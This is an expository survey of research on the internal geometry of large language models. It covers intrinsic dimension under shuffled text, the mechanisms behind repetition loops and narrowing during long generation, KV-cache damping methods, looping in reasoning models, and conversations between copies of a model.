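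In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each token's activation and its second and fourth nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius r grows roughly as r^d, so the fourth neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the second. That is twice as far in one dimension but only 7% further in ten.

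In one study, researchers ran 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens through four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each passage, the intrinsic dimension of the token representations peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling the text raised the peak. In one test passage, the peak was higher when the shuffled blocks were smaller. Passages that were harder for the models to predict also had a higher intrinsic dimension.

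Shuffling therefore doesn't confine the tokens of a passage to fewer dimensions, but they could still move closer together. Intrinsic dimension depends on the ratios between distances, so it would stay the same if every distance in a token cloud shrank to a thousandth of its size. It also ignores any vector common to all the tokens, which raises their cosine similarity without changing the distances between them. Vectors can therefore become more alike in more disordered text, as Sun and Hsieh found, while their intrinsic dimension rises.

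Studies that take one vector from each of many prompts find the opposite effect. Viswanathan and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with another measure. They used 1,000 Wikipedia sequences per condition and ended every sequence with a full stop, so the last vectors could differ only because of the preceding text. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, these vectors tended to span fewer dimensions when the text was shuffled, as did vectors taken four tokens from the end.

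Haim and McNamee measured the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the squared singular values. Like effective rank, it counts the directions that a set of vectors uses, so a curved wire can have a high participation ratio even though its intrinsic dimension is 1. They tested sequences of 15 tokens and of 500 to 600 tokens, so the comparison covered short text as well as long.

The results can all be true because the token vectors within one passage and the last-token vectors from many passages are different sets of points. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions. The tokens of each ordered passage lie along their own line, which points in a random direction. The dimension within a passage is 1, but last-token vectors from many passages spread over all 100 dimensions. Now suppose shuffling makes the tokens of every passage fill the same 10-dimensional region. The dimension within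 a passage rises from 1 to 10, while the dimension across passages falls from 100 to 10.

The likely explanation is similar to this example, though real activations are less tidy. Tokens in a coherent passage share a subject and constrain one another, which keeps their cloud simple. Different coherent passages have different subjects, so their last-token vectors vary in many ways. Shuffling loosens the constraints within each passage and removes much of the meaning that distinguishes one passage from another. Viswanathan and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their main point is that last tokens from unrelated prompts have little in common, which explains the high dimension across prompts better than it explains why shuffling lowers it.

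### Which unfamiliar content causes convergence

Unfamiliar inputs make representations converge in some cases but not in others. Adversarial images and speckled faces activate the directions that the trained weights respond to, and the predictions move away from the constant. Convergence is more likely when an input produces only a weak signal in those directions, as with blurred faces, or when one extreme value outweighs the rest of the prompt, as in the small regression models. Unseen tokens are a separate case because training has already made their vectors similar.

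When text is shuffled, the representations of different prompts converge mildly at most. Their last-token vectors use fewer dimensions but can still lie far apart. None of these experiments shows all the tokens of one input merging into a single direction, as ALBERT's tokens do when the model runs past its trained depth.

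## Loops and narrowing during long generation

When a model generates text, every layer adds a key and a value for each new token to the KV cache. Later tokens attend to these, so earlier output influences what the model generates next. Suppose a model has written "the work of art" and later writes "the work" again. Some attention heads attend to "of", the word that followed the earlier occurrence, and raise its score. If the model then generates "of", the match becomes longer and the score of "art" rises too. After a few repetitions, the copied word can be far more likely than any alternative.

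This feedback comes from the text in the context, not from the cache, which only stores numbers the model would otherwise recompute.

The method of picking tokens also affects looping and narrowing. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the likely tokens even more likely.

Feedback can lead to a single repeated token, a repeated phrase or a gradual narrowing. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) defines a cycle of length n as text in which, from some position onwards, every token equals the one n places later. When n = 1, the text has reached a fixed point, a single token that repeats. In looped models, by contrast, a fixed point is an activation that stays the same when the layers are applied again.

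Generated text can narrow without falling into an exact cycle. Du and Tanaka-Ishii reproduce a continuation of a text on the philosopher Heidegger that repeats nearly the same sentence with a different concept each time, stating that each one "is a fundamental aspect of Dasein's being".

Du and Tanaka-Ishii illustrate the feedback with a point that jumps towards the left or right of a plane. The average of its past horizontal positions biases each jump. If that average is 1, the chance of another jump to the right is 73% at a temperature of 2 and 98% at a temperature of 0.5. In their simulations, the point moved over the whole area at temperatures of 2 and 1 but stayed on one side at 0.5. They offer this only as an analogy because a language model's feedback is far more complicated.

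### How a loop starts

Loops can begin abruptly. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models prompts designed to cause loops, such as an instruction to draft a passage, correct it, expand it and start again. The variety of the output stayed high for a while, then dropped sharply and did not recover. Smaller models failed earlier and more often.

In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) separate the probability of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it. Let R be the probability of entering a loop, ρ the highest probability of staying in it for one more token, and ℓ the number of consecutive steps after which a text counts as repetitive. Ignoring texts that leave a loop and enter again, the probability of a repetitive text is at most R·ρ^ℓ. With ℓ = 100, the factor ρ^ℓ is 0.37 if ρ is 0.99, but only 0.006 if ρ is 0.95. Having a few more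 plausible tokens that lead out of the loop at each step can therefore prevent most long loops.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much a loop depends on its first tokens. With greedy decoding, 26.6% of the texts from a Llama model were repetitive. When they changed the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's two most likely candidates, and let the model continue, repetition fell to 10.8%. The change caused the fall, because greedy decoding would otherwise have reproduced the same loop. But 41% of the texts that had looped still ended up in a loop, so the model could often reach one without those two tokens.

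With sampling, the same change reduced repetition from 5.9% to 0.7%. This result is less informative because resampling the looping texts without the change would also have removed most of the loops. If those texts had looped again at the original rate, only 0.35% of all texts would have remained repetitive.

### Why loops last

Repetition makes further repetition more likely. Mahaut and Franzon found that in Pythia, a family of open language models, the probability of the next token in a cycle rose with each repetition. The entropy of the predictions fell towards zero, leaving almost no alternatives to sample.

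Xu and colleagues explain part of this persistence with rotary position encoding, in which the attention score between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them. In a 20-token loop, each query and key is nearly equal to the one 20 tokens earlier. Every pair of tokens in the current cycle therefore gets nearly the same score as the matching pair one cycle earlier. If attention stays within the recent text, its output repeats as well. This argument assumes the loop has already formed, so it cannot explain how one starts.

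Their remedy deletes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the distant text, and the recent tokens outside the repetition. On prompts that made Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B loop in 93.5% to 100% of runs, it cut the rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Pruning the cache continuously, instead of waiting for a loop, left the rate at 79.8%. Recent repeated text is therefore a major reason that loops continue.

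However, deleting it does not remove the tendency to loop, since LoopGuard still had to intervene about five times per text on average. The measured rates may leave out runs that looped for a while and then stopped, because Xu and colleagues counted a run as a loop only if it used at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed.

Other methods of saving memory can make loops slightly more common. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are often the repeated ones. On the prompts that asked for endless revision, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 99.8% of runs with H2O and 93.5% with the full cache.

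Different mechanisms can produce the same repeated text. Mahaut and Franzon collected ordinary prompts after which Pythia began to loop. They then built prompts that already contained two copies of the repeated phrase, so that the model produced the same loop by continuing a visible pattern. Pythia's confidence was high from the first cycle with the ordinary prompts, but started low and rose quickly with the copied phrases.

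Mahaut and Franzon also estimated which next token each attention head favoured. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads supported both the loops that followed ordinary prompts and those that followed copied phrases. Another head supported only the first kind, and another only the second. After ordinary prompts, the two shared heads reached their full effect only once the text contained two copies of the phrase, which suggests that copying sustains many loops that something else has started. But they did not switch any of these heads off, so the results do not prove that the heads cause the repetition.

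### Measuring how much of the space a text explores

Counting repeated words misses texts that keep changing their wording without going anywhere. The correlation dimension of Du and Tanaka-Ishii instead measures how a sequence of states fills the space around it. For states x₁ to x_t, let C(ε) be the share of all pairs that lie less than ε apart. The correlation dimension is the number d for which

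C(ε) ∝ ε^d

as ε becomes small and the sequence becomes long. If the states spread evenly along a line, doubling ε doubles the share of close pairs, so d is 1. If they spread over a flat surface, doubling ε multiplies the share by four, so d is 2.

With a finite text, one can only estimate d as the slope of log C(ε) against log ε over a chosen range of distances, and the choice of range affects the result. Du and Tanaka-Ishii used distances from 500 to 1,200, and they found that a smaller range from their earlier work was too sensitive to small changes to track a text over time. At a dimension of 8, the share of pairs within 1,200 is about 1,100 times the share within 500.

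Du and Tanaka-Ishii represent each state as a vector of next-token log-probabilities, not activations, and sum the entries into 10,000 groups to save computation. The log-probabilities come directly from the last token's final activation, but the unembedding matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so distances between predictions can differ from distances between activations. These measurements also don't show what happens in earlier layers.

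Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base to continue the first 1,000 tokens of the Heidegger text. At lower temperatures, exact loops became more common and the dimension fell further. The dimension also fell in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though somewhat less. At a temperature of 1, it also fell for most of 60 other texts.

In one run, the dimension stayed steady during normal text and dropped sharply as the text narrowed. Distinct-2, the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, fell only once the repetition was obvious. Entropy fluctuated well before the loop, so it gave no clear warning. One run isn't enough to show how early the dimension usually falls.

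Exact loops almost automatically lower the estimated dimension of the states. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and then writes a 20-token sentence 40 times, about 1% of all pairs of states are nearly identical. Suppose that without the loop, 0.001% of pairs were within a distance of 500 of each other and 1.1% were within 1,200. The loop adds about 1 percentage point to each share, which reduces the estimated dimension from 8 to about 0.85. The link between loops and low dimension therefore doesn't show that narrowing causes loops.

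In more informative tests, Du and Tanaka-Ishii adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the entropy of the next-token distribution constant. Loops still became common when the entropy was low. At an entropy of 2.0, equivalent to a choice between about seven equally likely tokens, exact loops were less common, but the dimension still fell and the text repeated templates or ideas in slightly different words.

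Collapse can occur without entropy falling towards zero, because entropy measures the number of options at one step, while dimension measures how much the model's states vary between steps. For example, a model could repeat the same sentence forever, choosing one of seven adjectives at the same point each time. The entropy at that point would stay constant, but the model's states would vary little.

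### Damping persistent directions in the value cache

Du and Tanaka-Ishii then tried to prevent the narrowing by changing the stored values. For each layer, they look for directions in which the value vectors change slowly from one token to the next. If Σ is the covariance of the values and Σ_Δ the symmetrised covariance between each value and the next one, these directions u satisfy

Σ_Δ u = λ Σ u.

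The number λ is the correlation between successive values along u. It is near 1 if the values hardly change from token to token and near 0 if successive values are unrelated.

High persistence is normal to some extent, since the largest λ was close to 1 in most layers even in a run that did not collapse. During collapse, the largest λ in some layers rose even closer to 1 while the second largest fell towards 0, so a single direction dominated.

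The method reduces every direction whose λ exceeds 0.8. If the columns of U are these directions, each application changes the stored values V to

V − 0.7 Γ V U Uᵀ,

where Γ makes the change weaker for older tokens. It removes about 70% of the newest token's component along these directions, and about 42% of the component 100 tokens back. The stored keys stay the same.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii counted a text as "non-collapse" if its correlation dimension stayed above 8.

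| Setting | Tokens generated | Non-collapse, standard | Non-collapse, damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy fixed at 1.0 | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |

Damping the same number of random directions with the same strength worked less well. This is evidence that persistent content in the cache helps cause the collapse, because Du and Tanaka-Ishii changed the stored values directly instead of only observing them. The control is imperfect, though, because random directions may contain less of the variation between values than the persistent ones do, so damping them may change the cache less.

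The method also doesn't address every cause of collapse, since 44% of texts still collapsed at a temperature of 0.7. Because the correlation dimension defines success, a change that only made predictions more erratic could look like an improvement. Ratings by two language models showed no clear difference in quality between damped and standard texts that had avoided collapse. But one of the models, GPT-5-mini, gave both kinds only 2 to 3 points out of 10 for introducing new content, so a text can have a dimension above 8 and still add little that is new.

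### When the context fades to a statistic

Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, propose that long contexts cause repetition because attention keeps only a statistical summary of them. They treat the input as a random sequence whose statistical properties do not change over time. As the sequence grows, the output of an attention head for the current token x_t approaches

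γ · Θ_V Σ Θ_Kᵀ Θ_Q x_t.

Here Θ_Q, Θ_K and Θ_V are the query, key and value matrices, Σ is the covariance of the tokens' vectors, and γ is a positive number that depends on the query. Earlier tokens affect the output only through Σ, so two contexts with the same covariance and the same last token would give the same output.

The result extends to several layers with skip connections and feed-forward layers. If h_t is the final activation and F is a fixed function, Xu and Fang prove that

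E‖h_t − F(x_t)‖² ≤ C/t,

where E denotes the average and C does not depend on the length t. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens cuts the limit on the squared error to a quarter, which halves the corresponding distance. The next token's probabilities then depend almost entirely on the current token. A process with this property is a first-order Markov chain.

Such a chain can easily get stuck in a loop. If "very" most often leads to "very", greedy decoding repeats it forever. If "yes" leads to "and" and "and" leads to "yes", it alternates between the two. The theorem resembles the result that the variance of attention outputs vanishes over long inputs, and it implies a broad form of last-token collapse.

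Real text violates several of the assumptions. Topics change, and a name that appears once may determine an answer thousands of tokens later. The theorem also requires the token vectors to have an elliptical distribution, which is a linear transformation of a distribution that looks the same in every direction. A finite vocabulary cannot satisfy this exactly, because rotating a finite set of points would move some of them to places where there were none. This may not matter much, since Xu and Fang prove a weaker form of the single-layer result without the elliptical assumption, in which attention still approaches an average that depends only on the query and the overall distribution of tokens.

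The bound on attention scores matters more. The theorem requires the scores for a given query to have a standard deviation of at most 1. Many heads may satisfy this, but a highly selective one, like the sharpest head in Gemma 7B, almost certainly does not. Such heads can retrieve a single token from a long text, which the theorem rules out in the limit. The theorem's model also omits positional encoding, so it has no head that reliably finds the previous token.

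The repeated sentence in the loop that Du and Tanaka-Ishii reproduce contains both "art is" and "art as". A deterministic first-order chain on tokens would always follow "art" with the same token, so it could not produce this loop. The model must still have been using more of its context than the last token, so the Markov limit cannot explain the loop at this length.

The theorem's assumptions also fail once a loop has formed, though the theorem might still describe how a model approaches one. The assumptions require distant parts of the text to become nearly independent, but in a perfect cycle one token determines every later token. They also require the token vectors to vary in every direction, which 20 repeating tokens cannot do in a space of thousands of dimensions.

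Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts can change over time and that their theory may not cover unfamiliar contexts. Their experiments used synthetic data and attention with random or hand-set weights. The results confirm the single-layer formula and a related result about regression, but the experiments did not test repetition in a language model.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so loops have more chances to form. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of length 30 at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%.

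Many small reasoning models are trained on text written by a larger "teacher" model. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues regard errors in learning as a main cause of looping. In one example, they gave the teacher the student's text up to the start of the final loop, and the teacher made progress from there, which shows that the text did not force every model into a loop.

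They describe two ways in which such errors can cause loops. In the simpler one, the student model can't tell which step would make progress. Suppose its teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 14%. Starting over keeps its 30% probability, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. Small Transformers trained on a path-finding task with these proportions looped heavily at low temperature.

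Representational collapse may be one cause of loops. Pipis and colleagues point out that a model can loop if it represents many different contexts alike, since it must then spread its probability over the steps that suit any of them. They did not measure whether this occurs in real reasoning models.

In the second mechanism, the model has several good options but slightly overrates one of them. When a similar situation comes up, it overrates the same option and picks it again. One student model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again.

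Raising the temperature reduced looping in both cases, but it didn't correct what the model had learned. At high temperature, the students still wrote longer responses than the teacher. Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 700 tasks likely to cause loops, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Repeated digits appeared in the output of every kind of model, but repeated statements were mainly a problem in reasoning models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output repeated statements in 45% of its responses, while each base and instruction-tuned model did so in fewer than 3%.

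Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 29%, 27% and 31% of the tasks. In the same tests, the rate for DeepSeek-trained Qwen models did fall, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The lack of a significant overall link conflicts less with the results of Pipis and colleagues than it seems to, because their comparison started at 1.5 billion parameters and used lower temperatures. Larger models seem to loop less in some families and on some tasks, but size doesn't reliably prevent looping.

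### Activations inside a loop

Few studies measure activations directly while a model generates long text. The clearest measurements come from Duan and colleagues, who studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They compared the activations of the same token, such as "But" at the start of a paragraph, in consecutive cycles of a loop. As the loop continued, the cosine similarity approached 1 across the layers and the difference between the vectors almost vanished.

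Copies of the same token in different cycles should have similar activations even in a model that is working normally, because the token follows nearly the same recent text each time. This similarity does not show that different tokens in the loop became alike, since a cycle can keep returning to the same set of clearly different activations. To find out whether the model adds any collapse beyond the similarity caused by repetition, one could give it the same repeated text as an ordinary input and compare different tokens as well as copies of one token.

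The similarity between activations in successive cycles helps explain why a loop continues. If the activation in the tenth cycle is almost the same as in the ninth, the model makes almost the same prediction. The small remaining difference would have to encode the fact that the text has already repeated ten times. Counting a long string of ones is a similar problem.

Duan and colleagues also averaged the final-layer activations of each sentence and grouped the averages into 200 clusters. The sequence of clusters began to repeat before the wording did, while the model was restating the same ideas in different words. Tracking the clusters therefore detected the loop earlier than a search for identical text, though a careful reader might have noticed it just as early.

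Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 others. In the looping responses, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more attention before the wording began to repeat. They concluded that this attention drives the loop. The evidence is also consistent with the model starting new attempts over and over because it has no way to solve the problem. The extra attention to "Wait" could then result from those attempts rather than cause the loop.

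### Models in conversation with themselves

Conversations between two copies of a chat model can also settle into a narrow pattern. In informal experiments posted online, pairs of copies were invited to discuss anything and exchanged messages for 30 turns. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design ever more detailed procedures, while copies of Grok drifted into mystical wordplay. Some pairs spent much of the conversation saying goodbye.

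The pattern depended on training. At one late stage of fine-tuning, all five conversations between copies of the open model OLMo became exact loops of two messages. The finished version discussed varied topics, although some of its conversations still ended in long exchanges of differently worded farewells.

These experiments measured behaviour but not activations, and the results can be explained without a collapse of the model's states. If a model has learned to answer thanks with thanks and a farewell with a farewell, two copies can keep exchanging them indefinitely. The setting is also unusual for an assistant, since neither side has a request to make.

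### Whether loops require excessive length

Many loops begin well within the lengths used in training. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and generated at most 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The output repeated itself in 82% of cases. Pythia's training texts were 2,048 tokens long, so training had covered these lengths and positions. The loops that Lee and colleagues studied appeared within 200 generated tokens after a 50-token prompt.

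Loops in the other experiments began later but still at ordinary output lengths. LoopGuard mostly intervened between 800 and 1,300 tokens into the output, although that range depends on its detector and on prompts that Xu and colleagues designed to cause loops. Even the 4,000-token continuations of Du and Tanaka-Ishii were far shorter than the 32,768 tokens that Qwen3-4B can handle.

Loops can therefore occur within the trained context length, so attention dispersion beyond that length cannot be their general cause. The text itself may still be out of distribution. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word at each step, which produces sequences that people rarely write, and text that has already repeated a sentence several times is even more unusual. A small error can lead the model to generate such text, which then makes further repetition more likely.

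Longer generation also gives loops more chances to start. If each token had a 0.1% chance of starting a loop and loops never ended, 63% of texts would be looping after 1,000 tokens and 98% after 4,000, even if the model handled long inputs perfectly.
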